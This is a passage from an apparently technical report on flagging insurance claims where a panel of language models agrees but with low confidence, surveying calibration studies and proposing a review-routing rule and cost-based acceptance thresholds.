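| Moderate for depression | 80.6% | 75.6% | 71.1% |
| Strong for depression | 85.0% | 82.8% | 75.0% |

Confidence was lowest, at 64.4%, when the evidence was balanced and facts were missing. In the balanced cases, the model tended to answer "depression" rather than choose at random. The skiing claim shows the same pattern, with one default answer and confidence in the low sixties.

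Missing facts themselves had a modest effect on confidence. In the balanced cases, confidence was less than six points lower when facts were missing than when the information was clear. Across all trials, missing facts lowered confidence by 4.8 points after Nazzal controlled for the strength of the remaining evidence and the wording of the prompt. Conflicting evidence had almost no effect on confidence.

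A floor of 65% on these averages would flag one of the five groups with missing facts. A floor of 72% would flag three of them, along with the other two balanced groups, where a request for more information would also be reasonable. The 72% floor would miss the remaining two groups with missing facts, which had strong evidence, but the model got every one of those cases right. In the four groups that had a correct diagnosis and missing facts, the model was right on 34 of 36 trials, because the rest of the file is often enough without the missing fact.

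When asked directly whether it needed more information, the model answered correctly in all 45 trials with missing facts. A model that always said yes would also get those 45 right, but it would get the other 90 trials wrong. The tested model answered 68 of those 90 correctly.

These results are only suggestive. The 64.4% comes from nine trials, with three invented patients each described in three wordings. GPT-4.1 nano is a small model from 2025. Because one model gave all the answers, rather than a panel of models, the drift towards depression shows that this model had a default, not that other models would share it. Nazzal ran the same trials on four more OpenAI models. The strongest, GPT-5.5, also varied its confidence with the evidence and the quality of the information.

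### Adding hints one at a time

If confidence falls when facts are missing, it should rise as the model receives them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this with two guessing games in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026). In one, the model has to name a secret city and gets one hint per turn, for example that the city is in Asia, then that it is inland, then that it has a tropical climate. In the other, it has to name a secret object. After every hint, the model makes its best guess and the researchers measure its confidence. They tested four open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and fixed the hints in advance so that every model received the same ones.

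They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each stage of the game. They also measured whether confidence rose from turn to turn, using Kendall's τ:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

For a game of *n* turns, *C* is the number of pairs of turns in which confidence was higher in the later turn, and *D* is the number in which it was lower. A value of 1 means that confidence always rose, and 0 means that there was no trend.

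Stated confidence performed poorly. In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B guessed right on 19% of turns, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 66 percentage points, with a τ of only 0.17.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a *sufficiency question*, which asks whether the hints so far are enough to make the model's answer the only correct one. If dozens of cities still fit after three hints, the model should say that the hints are insufficient, even if it guessed the right city. The researchers read the probability that the model gave to "sufficient" rather than asking it for a number, so the method needs access to those probabilities. For the same model and game, the average gap fell to 5 points and τ rose to 0.82.

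Confidence might also rise just because the conversation gets longer. To check, the researchers replaced a real hint with a placebo, such as a question about whether this is a valid hint, answered "Yes". The table gives the average readings in the city game, in percent.

| Model | Stated: before | After placebo | After real hint | Sufficiency: before | After placebo | After real hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
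| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 90 | 88 | 44 | 46 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71 | 74 | 84 | 14 | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69 | 68 | 60 | 41 | 20 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76 | 73 | 83 | 65 | 53 | 52 |

For three of the four models, the sufficiency reading was clearly higher after a real hint than after a placebo. Stated confidence was less consistent. After a real hint, it didn't change for the small Llama and fell by nine points for the small Qwen.

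The sufficiency question also had failures. With Qwen2.5 72B, a real hint lowered the reading about as much as a placebo did. In the object game, that model's stated confidence rose slightly more consistently than its sufficiency reading. The large drops after placebos are also a fault, although Zhang and colleagues count them as a strength. A useless exchange takes no information away, so it shouldn't lower the reading.

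The layout of the information also affected the sufficiency reading. When the researchers put the same hints into a single summary instead of a conversation, accuracy barely changed, but the small Qwen model's reading in the object game fell from 63% to 13%. A claim file is more like the summary, so a threshold chosen on conversations would be wrong for claim files.

In a newer medical test, models also reacted to text that contained nothing new. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) used two versions of diagnostic cases, one with repeated findings added and one with irrelevant text added. The models' next response differed between the versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

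### How reliable the sufficiency question is

An operator who can't see a model's internal probabilities can still ask the model whether the material is sufficient and accept its answer as given. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, put that question to GPT-4o on eleven sets of questions and texts. Its accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. It was most accurate when the answer depended on specific facts that the text either included or left out, and less accurate when answering required inference.

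Their alternative is to ask a small model five times what is missing. A program then picks the most typical reply, and GPT-4o checks whether the text really lacks that information. This was more accurate on nine of the eleven sets. On questions about BBC articles, for example, accuracy rose from 64% to 79%.

On one of the other two sets, accuracy fell from 78% to 58% because GPT-4o accepted reasonable inferences where the benchmark required an explicit statement. One text called stress a hazard for teachers, but its sentence about burnout had been deleted and the benchmark labeled the text insufficient. When Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to reject inferences, accuracy rose to 90%.

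The skiing claim has the same problem. A lenient reader could infer from the general policy wording that the traveller has only standard cover and call the file sufficient, while a strict reader would ask for the schedule. The insurer has to specify the standard in the prompt, or different models may apply different ones.

Models' internal activations also seem to indicate when information is missing, even when their answers don't. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of six open models to detect questions that couldn't be answered from the information given. Probes trained to detect missing information in one set of maths problems also detected it in another, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97. For text passages, the range was 0.77 to 0.90. The models often answered the unanswerable questions anyway.

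### When confidence doesn't fall

In *ConfidenceBench*, the better models lowered their confidence on unknowable questions, but other studies have found much smaller drops or none. In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues asked models 500 medical exam questions, first normally and then with the correct option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

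| Model | Average confidence, correct option present | Average confidence, correct option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence of 0.80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.87 | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 16% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 24% | 76% |

The last two columns cover the questions with no correct option. On these, confidence barely fell for the two GPT-4o models and rose for the two small open models, so a panel of these four would rarely trigger a low-confidence flag.

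GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" half as often as GPT-4o, but about 75% of its wrong answers had a confidence below 0.80, compared with about 30% for GPT-4o. An operator who looked only at how often each model declined to answer would rank GPT-5 below GPT-4o, even though GPT-5's confidence was the more useful warning of a wrong answer.

This experiment is weaker evidence about missing facts than it looks, because it removed the correct answer from the options but left the description of the patient complete. A doctor who knew the answer would notice that it wasn't listed, but that is a different skill from noticing that a file lacks a test result. The confidence averages also appear to include answers of "insufficient information", for which high confidence was justified.

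Tahermazandarani and colleagues also warned the models that clinical details might be incomplete, without changing the questions. Average confidence moved by about 0.04 at most. That was reasonable, since nothing was missing, but it suggests that a warning in the prompt won't do much to make a panel more cautious.

A logic puzzle can remove the deciding fact more cleanly. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) uses puzzles in which an object is in one of three boxes, only one box is ruled out, and the question is whether the object is in a particular one of the other two. Qwen3-4B sounded certain 14% of the time when it answered such puzzles in words, but it gave a 5 for 80% of them when it had to score its confidence from 1 to 5.

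The researchers then amplified 20 internal features that they had linked to uncertainty. This corrected 32 of the 34 answers that had wrongly sounded certain, but only 1 of the 241 wrong scores. In this model, a score of 5 was a default separate from those features. Qwen3-4B is small, and the researchers had turned off its reasoning, so larger models may do better.

Fluent explanations are no better a guide to whether a model has enough information. In *CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), doctors removed clues step by step from 40 rare cases. GPT-4o mini's diagnostic accuracy fell from 95% to 32.5%, but the doctors still rated the clarity of its explanations 0.88 out of 1 with the most clues removed.

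The most direct test of whether confidence follows the evidence dates from October 2026. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, gave models the same question with different parts of its evidence. They sampled ten answers each time to estimate the model's chance of being right, and compared this with its confidence before answering. For two versions *s* and *t* of the evidence, they want

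$$c_t-c_s\approx p_t-p_s$$

where *c* is the confidence and *p* is the chance of being right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, since a model that always states its overall accuracy is calibrated but never reveals that a schedule is missing.

Li and colleagues measured how closely changes in a model's confidence tracked changes in its chance of being right as they added evidence. For the two largest models they tested, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation for stated confidence was between 0.22 and 0.41 on two sets of diagnostic cases and one set of multi-step questions. So stated confidence responds to the evidence, but weakly. They also measured the models' probability of choosing to answer over asking for more information, which is a version of the sufficiency question. This probability had a higher correlation than stated confidence in five of the six comparisons, usually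 by a small margin.

The models' average sufficiency reading rose with the amount of evidence, even when the deciding part was missing. On some questions that needed three facts in sequence, the average reading was 0.71 when the models had only the first two, but they were right 6% of the time. A claim file with an invoice, a medical report and the policy wording but no schedule could produce the same mistake, because it looks complete.

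Li and colleagues fixed much of this by training the models to predict how often they succeeded with each selection of evidence. The reading for the first two facts fell to 0.16, and the correlations rose to between 0.45 and 0.72. Training only on complete evidence worked less well, presumably because the model then had no examples of missing evidence to learn from.

If confidence stays high when a fact is missing, the result is an ordinary shared error made with high confidence, like the 13% to 22% of unanimous answers that were wrong on three medical question sets in *Unanimously Wrong* (2026).

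### Other causes of the same pattern

A panel can also be unanimous and unsure when the file is complete. An insurer can test whether a fact is missing by supplying an invented version of it. Here, it can run the panel once with a made-up schedule that lists the winter sports option and once with one that doesn't. If the panel confidently answers "covered" with the first and "not covered" with the second, the claim depends on the schedule. The insurer can also run the panel with an irrelevant document of similar length, to check whether adding any document has the same effect.

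The test also works in reverse, by removing information from complete files. *MedClarify* (2026) describes hiding one type of clinical fact at a time, such as symptoms or laboratory findings, and measuring how much accuracy fell. An insurer could do the same with old claims to learn which documents are worth requesting.

Unanimous low confidence can come from irreducible chance rather than a missing document. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra information can raise a prediction of heads above 50%. Similarly, if an insurer asks whether a traveller's wrist will need a second operation, the panel may agree on "no" at 0.60 even with every existing record in the file. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) also notes that no available evidence can close some gaps. To check for this, the insurer can ask a claims handler to name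 a document that exists now and would settle the question. If there is none, requesting more documents only delays the decision.

Some models are routinely underconfident. On Nazzal's cases, GPT-5.5 was right in all 108 trials that had a correct diagnosis, but its average confidence was only 79%. Running the panel on complete files with known outcomes can reveal this. If the panel also averages about 0.60 there and is nearly always right, its low confidence is weak evidence that the original file is missing information. The invented schedules can also reveal underconfidence, because an underconfident panel will switch its answer between them while its confidence stays near 0.60.

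In a contested judgement, people have all the facts but disagree about what they mean. Suppose the policy excludes "reckless" behaviour and the traveller was skiing on a closed run. More documents won't settle whether that was reckless. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 made errors on 3 of 79 cases where human annotators were confident and on 6 of 21 where they were unsure. The samples are small, but the other models showed the same pattern. To tell a contested judgement from a missing fact, the insurer can have several experienced handlers review the file separately. If they reach different decisions, the rule needs clarifying, but if they all ask for the same document, the insurer needs to add it to the file.

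The answer format can produce both the agreement and the low confidence. Models may prefer the first option or the word "no", and in Nazzal's trials, naming the two diagnoses instead of labelling them A and B lowered confidence by 3.2 points. To test for this, the insurer can reverse the options, or ask whether the policy excludes the claim instead of whether it covers it. If the panel still refuses the claim at about the same confidence, its default answer is tied to the claim rather than the format. If it answers "no" to both questions, the format is causing the answer, because "no" refuses the claim under one wording and pays it under the other.

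### How much a flag tells the insurer

The insurer can't run all these tests on every claim, so it needs to know how often a flagged file really is incomplete. Take an invented insurer where 10% of files lack a fact that would settle or change the answer. Low-confidence unanimity flags 40% of the incomplete files and 3% of the complete ones. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{incomplete}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.40\times0.10}{0.40\times0.10+0.03\times0.90}=\frac{0.040}{0.067}\approx0.60$$

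Out of 1,000 files, 100 are incomplete, and the rule flags 40 of them. It also flags 27 of the 900 complete files. About 60% of the 67 flagged files are incomplete, six times the overall rate, so asking for documents is worthwhile when a file is flagged. But the rule misses the other 60 incomplete files. They make up 6.4% of the 933 files without a flag, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a file is complete.

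The result depends heavily on how common incomplete files are, even if the flag works equally well everywhere.

| Share of files that are incomplete | Flagged per 1,000 | Share of flagged files that are incomplete | Incomplete files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37 | 21% | 12 |
| 10% | 67 | 60% | 60 |
| 30% | 141 | 85% | 180 |

False flags also matter. If 10% of all files are incomplete, and a habitually underconfident panel flags 10% of the complete files instead of 3%, only 31% of the flagged files are incomplete.

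The insurer could improve the rule by cutting the false-flag rate from 3% to 1.5%, or by raising the share of incomplete files it catches from 40% to 80%. Either change raises the share of flagged files that are incomplete to 75%, so the two look equally good if the insurer checks only the flagged files. But the first change still misses 60 incomplete files, while the second misses only 20.

Catching more cases of missing information probably requires a check that doesn't depend on the models' confidence. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a very small test on invented patients, in which a language model made diagnoses with 0.7 confidence without any laboratory results. A fixed rule that looked for the required laboratory values flagged all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had missed.

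## Building a rule that flags low-confidence unanimity

A flagging rule has to account for both whether a panel's answers agree and how confident the models are. The simplest way is to add measures of agreement and confidence into one score and compare it with a cut-off. Zhao and Liu (2025), in *Automated Quality Assessment for LLM-Based Complex Qualitative Coding*, do this for sorting passages of text into categories. Their method extends an earlier version they built for easier texts, which is the better worked example because its weights and cut-offs are fixed.

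### One score for agreement and confidence

In the earlier study, eight models read 71 passages from interviews with four people and decided whether each of ten themes was present. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For each decision, the method converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them to get *c̄*. It measures disagreement by the *entropy* of the votes. If a share *q* of the panel votes yes on a yes-or-no question, the entropy is

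$$d=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

which is 0 when the panel is unanimous and 1 when it splits evenly. The risk score is then

$$S=0.6\,(1-\bar c)+0.4\,d$$

The method accepts a decision automatically if the score is below 0.25, gives it a brief check from 0.25 up to 0.45, and sends it to full expert review at 0.45 or above.

The accepted group contained 35% of the decisions but only 5% of the errors, and fewer than 5% of the accepted decisions were wrong. The full-review group contained half the decisions and 87% of the errors. The study reports a 65% saving in manual work, but half the decisions still get a full review, so the saving can't exceed 50% unless the baseline is two people coding every passage, which is normal practice in this field.

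The later paper used harder texts with known answers: 390 US Supreme Court cases, 645 political news articles and 1,000 medical transcripts. Five models judged each text. A score sorted the texts into three tiers, and people would check 15% of the safest tier, 60% of the middle one and 95% of the riskiest. The reported reduction in checking was 44% to 47%, but this follows from the checking rates and the sizes of the tiers. Sorting the texts at random into tiers of those same sizes would reduce checking just as much.

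A better test is how many errors remain. The table shows this number, calculated from each tier's published accuracy, assuming that checking a wrong answer always corrects it.

| Cases | Checking saved | Still wrong, tiers set by the score | Still wrong, tiers set at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 43.8% | 11.5% | 14.8% |
| Political | 45.5% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| Medical | 46.9% | 12.5% | 17.5% |

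The score helped in all three fields, by far the most in politics. On the medical cases, it ranked two tiers in the wrong order. The models were right on 32.6% of the middle tier and 57.1% of the supposedly riskiest one, so the less accurate tier got the lighter check. More than half of the remaining medical errors were in the middle tier.

### How agreement hides doubt

Under the earlier method, the insurer refuses the skiing claim without anyone looking at it. The panel is unanimous, so *d* is 0, and its average confidence of 0.60 gives a score of 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24, just below the cut-off.

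Other panels show how the two parts of the score trade against each other.

| Panel | Average confidence | Vote entropy | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, unanimous | 0.95 | 0 | 0.030 | Accept |
| Eight models, unanimous | 0.59 | 0 | 0.246 | Accept |
| Eight models, seven to one | 0.95 | 0.544 | 0.247 | Accept |
| Eight models, seven to one | 0.90 | 0.544 | 0.277 | Brief check |
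| Five models, four to one | 1.00 | 0.722 | 0.289 | Brief check |

The unanimous panel with an average confidence of 0.59 scores almost the same as the seven-to-one panel with an average of 0.95. One dissenting vote out of eight raises the score about as much as a 36-percentage-point drop in average confidence, so agreement can offset a lot of doubt.

On a yes-or-no question, a model that picks the likelier answer shouldn't state a confidence below 0.50. A unanimous panel's score therefore can't exceed 0.30, which is too low to trigger full review. The panel's answer is accepted automatically if its average stated confidence is above about 0.583.

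The result also depends on how the operator converts the ratings. If every model gives a 3 out of 5, dividing by five makes the average 0.60, and the method accepts the decision. If the operator instead converts 1 to 0 and 5 to 1, with even steps between, the same ratings average 0.50, and the decision gets a brief check.

For high-risk fields such as medicine and law, the method's recommended "tightening" of the acceptance cut-off from 0.25 to 0.35 makes the problem worse. Lower scores are safer, so raising the cut-off loosens it. Every unanimous yes-or-no answer would then be accepted, even if all the models were guessing.

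A lower cut-off is stricter. At 0.12, a unanimous panel would need an average confidence above 0.80, but a single dissenter among eight would block acceptance even if all eight models were certain. Some insurers would accept that, but they could not set the confidence floor and the tolerance for dissent separately.

A combined score also hides the reason for concern. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, note the same problem with a panel's average probability for one answer, which can be close to 0.50 either because every model is unsure or because confident models support opposite answers. An insurer would want to look for a missing document in the first case and compare the models' readings in the second.

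The remedy is to set a separate minimum for average stated confidence. The system accepts an answer only if it meets this minimum, even if the answer is unanimous.

### The case for ignoring confidence

Confidence may not belong in the rule at all, and the best evidence against including it comes from the same two studies. In the earlier study, the researchers tried different weights for confidence and entropy, and the best fit gave confidence a weight of zero. They still chose a weight of 0.6, partly because it did better on six other datasets.

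That fit is weak evidence because its target was agreement between the models, not whether they were right. Entropy and agreement are calculated from the same votes. On a yes-or-no question, the size of the majority determines the entropy exactly, so entropy was bound to predict agreement well. The study's most striking result, that confidence and entropy together explain 97.9% of the variation in agreement, has the same flaw and rests on only ten data points, one for each theme.

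The later paper is harder to dismiss because it includes measurements of accuracy. The table shows each signal's correlation with accuracy and the weights Zhao and Liu fitted after putting both signals on a common scale.

| Cases | Correlation of confidence | Correlation of entropy | Weight on confidence | Weight on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | +0.114 | −0.203 | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| Political | +0.429 | −0.273 | 1.29 | 0.55 |
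| Medical | +0.104 | −0.179 | 0.39 | 1.43 |

Entropy predicted accuracy better on legal and medical cases, and confidence predicted it better on political ones. A single fit to all three sets gave entropy a weight of 1.74 and confidence only 0.10. The combined result is less certain because the paper reports two figures for the overall correlation between confidence and accuracy, 0.216 and 0.131. If the higher figure is right, confidence would correlate with accuracy about as strongly as entropy does (−0.218).

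The fitted weights also may not carry over to a panel that gives ordinary probabilities, because the prompt asked the models for "the risk that you will be punished if this prediction is wrong", on a scale from 0.50 to 0.99. Even a model that was certain of its answer had to report a risk of at least 0.50. The researchers then subtracted the reply from 1.5 to get the model's confidence.

Newer studies also support using agreement. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) used images of bowel tissue and found that agreement across five variants was better than every confidence signal at choosing which images to review. When all five variants agreed, 78.1% of the answers in the main set were right, compared with 17.6% when three or more disagreed.

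Stated confidence can also be too uniform to use. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026), a study of wireless network faults, 71% of the stated confidences were exactly 0.95, and their AUROC for finding cases that needed review was 0.57. A floor of 0.80 would rarely flag anything there.

### Why only confidence can sort unanimous panels

All this evidence compares the two signals over a mixture of split and unanimous panels. Entropy does well there because split panels are wrong more often. But it is zero for every unanimous panel, including, as Ba and colleagues point out, the ones that are wrong. Among unanimous panels, only confidence can vary.

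This makes confidence available, but it may not be good enough. The insurer needs to know whether confidence separates right from wrong answers within the unanimous group, and a correlation over all cases can't show that.

Ba and colleagues ran a similar test. They compared only decisions with the same pattern of votes, such as two four-to-one votes with the same dissenter. Because the votes matched, entropy necessarily had an AUROC of 0.5, while the models' average confidence had 0.621. That confidence came from token probabilities, so stated confidence might do better or worse. A score that also used the effects of reordering the answers or changing the marking instructions reached 0.693.

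*Unanimously Wrong* tested stated confidence on 746 medical exam questions for which eight samples from one small model all gave the same answer. The shared answer was wrong on 100 of them, and stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.599. If the confidences of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, sending the least confident 20% of these answers to review would catch about 29% of the errors. The error rate among the accepted answers would fall from 13.4% to about 11.8%, a small gain for reviewing a fifth of the cases.

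The researchers got better results by having the system retrieve documents that might contradict the unanimous answer, then asking the model the question eight more times with those documents included. Across three sets of medical questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong, but in only 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. Combining this check with the consistency of the model's explanations and the probability of its wording gave an AUROC of 0.730. Under the same bell-curve assumption, reviewing 20% of the answers would lower the error rate among accepted answers to about 9.2%.

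Evidence from reasoning models gives stronger support for using stated confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 17 subjects. Two samples per question either agree or don't, so agreement alone can't rank one matching pair above another. The table shows how AUROC changed when they averaged the agreement score with stated confidence.

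| Subjects | Agreement alone | Agreement and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.666 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| Law (one of the humanities) | 0.614 | 0.654 |

Most of the gain must come from using confidence to rank questions that tied on agreement, including those where both samples gave the same answer. Almost any weighting of the two signals worked about equally well, and performance dropped only when one had no weight. But the gain was small in law, the subject closest to reading an insurance policy. And on 50 science questions that Ding put to GPT-4.1 mini, combining the two signals predicted correctness no better than agreement alone.

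So a confidence floor is worth having, but as a modest filter. None of these experiments removed a deciding fact from the questions, so they measured how well confidence scores can be used to detect wrong answers, not incomplete files. An insurer would have to test for both on its own unanimous claims.

### The routing rule

Other systems already use separate triggers for low confidence and disagreement. *Transect* (2026), a tool for examining long runs by AI agents, sends some classifications to a second model for review if the stated confidence is below 0.6 or if less than 0.6 of the votes support the chosen label. *AgentDecept* (2026) flags a verdict for human assessment if the average confidence behind it is below 0.8 or if the vote isn't unanimous. It uses confidence only for routing, not as a calibrated probability.

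The skiing panel, at exactly 0.60, would barely pass the first test and would fail the second. The "or" protects against the flaw in the additive score, but which cases get flagged still depends on where the floor is set.

The rule below uses 0.80 as a placeholder for both the confidence floor and the acceptance threshold.

```text
FLOOR = 0.80

if a document on the checklist for this claim type is missing:
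    request it before running the panel

get an answer and a confidence from each model separately
if a reply is still unusable after one retry:
    send to review, reason "incomplete panel"; stop

correct each confidence with that model's own curve
average = mean of the corrected confidences

if all answers match and average >= FLOOR:
    accept, and audit a random sample

else if all answers match and average < FLOOR:
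    hold, reason "agreed but unsure"
    ask each model which missing fact could change its answer
    if a handler can name a document that would supply it:
        request the document and run the panel once more
    otherwise, or if the second run is also unsure:
        send to full review

else if the answers differ and average >= FLOOR:
    send to review, reason "confident disagreement"

else:
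    send to full review, reason "split and unsure"
```

The checklist comes first because an insurer shouldn't need to run five models to find out that a standard document is missing. It also catches gaps that the confidence floor misses because the models' stated confidence stays high. The confidence flag is mainly useful for missing facts that nobody thought to put on the list.

Accepted cases need a random audit because a shared error can produce a unanimous, high-confidence answer. The insurer could also try to contradict some of these answers with other documents, as in *Unanimously Wrong*. That step took a median of 114 seconds per question in the paper, compared with 72 seconds for generating the original answers, so running it on every claim could be slow.

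"Agreed but unsure" leads to a hold because a reviewer with the same file may reach the same answer as the panel. *When to Trust the Map* (2026), a paper on security flaws in cars, describes a similar system that accepts a match, sends it to an analyst, or holds it until more evidence or a new analysis is available. That system holds the matches with the lowest estimated probability of being right, whereas the rule here also requires a unanimous answer. Whether to request a particular document depends on its cost and how likely it is to change the decision.

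When asked which facts are missing, a model may name a document that doesn't exist or wouldn't settle anything, so a handler has to confirm the request. The limit of one repeat run keeps a claim from being rerun again and again while the customer waits.

When a case is labelled "confident disagreement", the reviewer should compare the passages behind each answer and look for an ambiguous clause or conflicting documents. If the same clause keeps causing disagreement, the insurer should clarify its guidance, which would save more work than reviewing each claim separately.

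A "split and unsure" case needs a full review from the beginning. A missing fact could also be the cause here, particularly when the models have no strong default answer. The rule doesn't hold the case automatically, but the reviewer should still ask what document would settle the claim.

An insurer can also let the models answer "not enough information". It should then treat that answer, when unanimous, as a request for documents, whatever the confidence. In *READY or Not* (2026), AI systems successfully handled 85.6% of the cases where they answered "yes", but only 54.4% of those where they reported a lack of data. Their average stated confidence fell only from 0.894 to 0.839. A confidence floor of 0.80 would miss many of the cases with missing data, even though the models had reported the problem.

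### What the reviewer should see

A flag is much less useful if the reviewer can't see the evidence behind it. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of instructions for AI coding agents, five of the six disagreements between reviewers came from two fields that the review sheet didn't show. An insurance reviewer should see the claim question, the policy clause that governs it, the relevant passages and a list of the documents on file.

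The reviewer should not see the panel's answer at first. *Unanimously Wrong* cites a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the doctors had training in using AI. Five matching answers could be even more persuasive than one. The review could follow *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), in which human auditors saw the rule, the question and the evidence, but not the models' judgements or one another's answers.

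The screen can still show the reason for the flag. For "agreed but unsure", it can show the average confidence and the missing facts listed in the models' responses, but not the shared answer. For "confident disagreement", it can show the competing readings side by side without the vote count. After the reviewer records a decision, the system can reveal the panel's answers and prompt the reviewer to explain any difference.

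The system should keep the original answers and confidences, the reason for the flag, any document requested and the final decision. These records let the insurer see which flags lead to changed decisions. *Transect* keeps a similar record, including the original label, the proposed one and whether the change went through.

### The skiing claim under the rule

Suppose the insurer's checklist for medical claims requires an invoice, a doctor's report and the general policy wording, but not the policy schedule. The file passes the checklist and all five models answer "not covered", but their corrected confidences still average 0.60. Under the rule, the system holds the claim as "agreed but unsure" and prompts each model to list what could change its answer.

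Four of the models mention the optional winter sports cover, so the handler gets the schedule from the policy system, which would show whether the traveller bought it, and runs the panel again. If the schedule lists the option, the models might all answer "covered" with an average confidence of 0.93, and the claim goes through. If it doesn't, they might all answer "not covered" at 0.95. The rule would accept that answer too, although an insurer that wants a person to approve every refusal would still send it to a handler.

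If one of the five models had answered "covered" on the first run, with the average still at 0.60, the claim would have gone to full review as "split and unsure". The handler could still have found the missing schedule, but only by asking what was absent from the file.

The rule would still let a refusal through if the models expected almost no travellers to buy winter sports cover, because their confidence would then be above the floor. To catch such claims, the insurer would have to add the schedule to its checklist, perhaps after an audit or a complaint from a customer who had paid for the cover.

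## Choosing a threshold from the costs of error, review and delay

The routing rule used 0.80 as a placeholder for the confidence an answer needs to go through without review. An insurer can replace it with a number based on its own costs if its confidences are calibrated. The method comes from C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it.

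### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *R* the cost of a review, including the customer's wait. Accepting the answer costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If reviewers always find the right answer, reviewing it costs *R*. The insurer should therefore accept when

$$(1-p)L<R\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-\frac{R}{L}$$

If a review costs 20 and an error costs 400, the threshold is 0.95. At that confidence, one answer in twenty is wrong, so accepting an answer without review costs 20 on average, the same as reviewing it. The placeholder of 0.80 would suit an insurer whose reviews also cost 20 but whose errors cost 100.

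If reviewers are wrong with probability *e*, the expected cost of a review rises from *R* to *R* + *eL*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *R*/*L* − *e*. With an error rate of 3%, roughly that of the human experts in *InsClaimBench*, the expected cost of a review is 32 and the threshold is 0.92.

| Loss from an error | Threshold, perfect reviewers | Threshold, reviewers wrong 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
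| 40 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

In the first row, reviewing a yes-or-no answer is never worthwhile, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.50. The threshold in the last column never goes above 0.97, however large the loss, because a reviewer who is wrong 3% of the time can't improve on an answer that is 97% likely to be right.

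The rule requires knowing only whether each claim's probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 0.80 threshold, which accepts an answer whether its probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An insurer with a threshold of 0.95 should therefore put most of its calibration effort into answers close to 0.95. It won't accept an answer with a stated confidence of 0.60, whether the true probability is 0.55 or 0.70.

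The units don't matter either. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the threshold for any three payoffs, where *U* is the payoff from a correct answer, a wrong one, or no answer:

$$p^*=\frac{U_{\text{none}}-U_{\text{wrong}}}{U_{\text{correct}}-U_{\text{wrong}}}$$

With payoffs of 0 for a correct answer, −400 for a wrong one and −20 for a review, the threshold is 380/400, or 0.95 again. Doubling all three payoffs, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the threshold.

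### Refusals and payments

The two kinds of error an insurer can make on a claim rarely cost the same. Suppose that wrongly paying the skier costs the insurer 400, and that wrongly refusing her costs 1,000 in total, because it leaves her with a hospital bill that the insurer should have covered and may lead to a complaint. With perfect reviewers, the threshold is 0.95 for accepting "covered" and 0.98 for accepting "not covered".

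These thresholds depend on whose losses the insurer counts. If only one wrongly refused customer in ten complained, and each complaint cost the insurer 1,000, its own average loss from a wrongful refusal would be 100. If it counted only that loss, the threshold for refusals would drop to 0.80, well below the one for payments, although customers would lose as much as before. An insurer that wants to treat customers fairly has to include their losses in *L*.

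Unequal costs can also change which answer is best. If the probability of "not covered" is 0.60, refusing the claim has an expected loss of 0.40 × 1,000 = 400, while paying it has an expected loss of 0.60 × 400 = 240. An insurer that had to decide on this file alone should pay, even though all five models answer "not covered". Refusing has the lower expected loss only when the probability of "not covered" is above 1,000/1,400, or about 0.71.

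### What the missing fact is worth

The insurer can get the policy schedule before deciding. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume again that both kinds of error cost 400, and that getting the schedule costs 15, including the cost of the extra delay. With the schedule, the panel is right 95% of the time.

| Action | Cost of the action | Chance of error | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
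| Accept the panel's answer | 0 | 40% | 160 |
| Send the same file to a reviewer | 20 | 40% | 180 |
| Get the schedule and rerun the panel | 15 | 5% | 35 |
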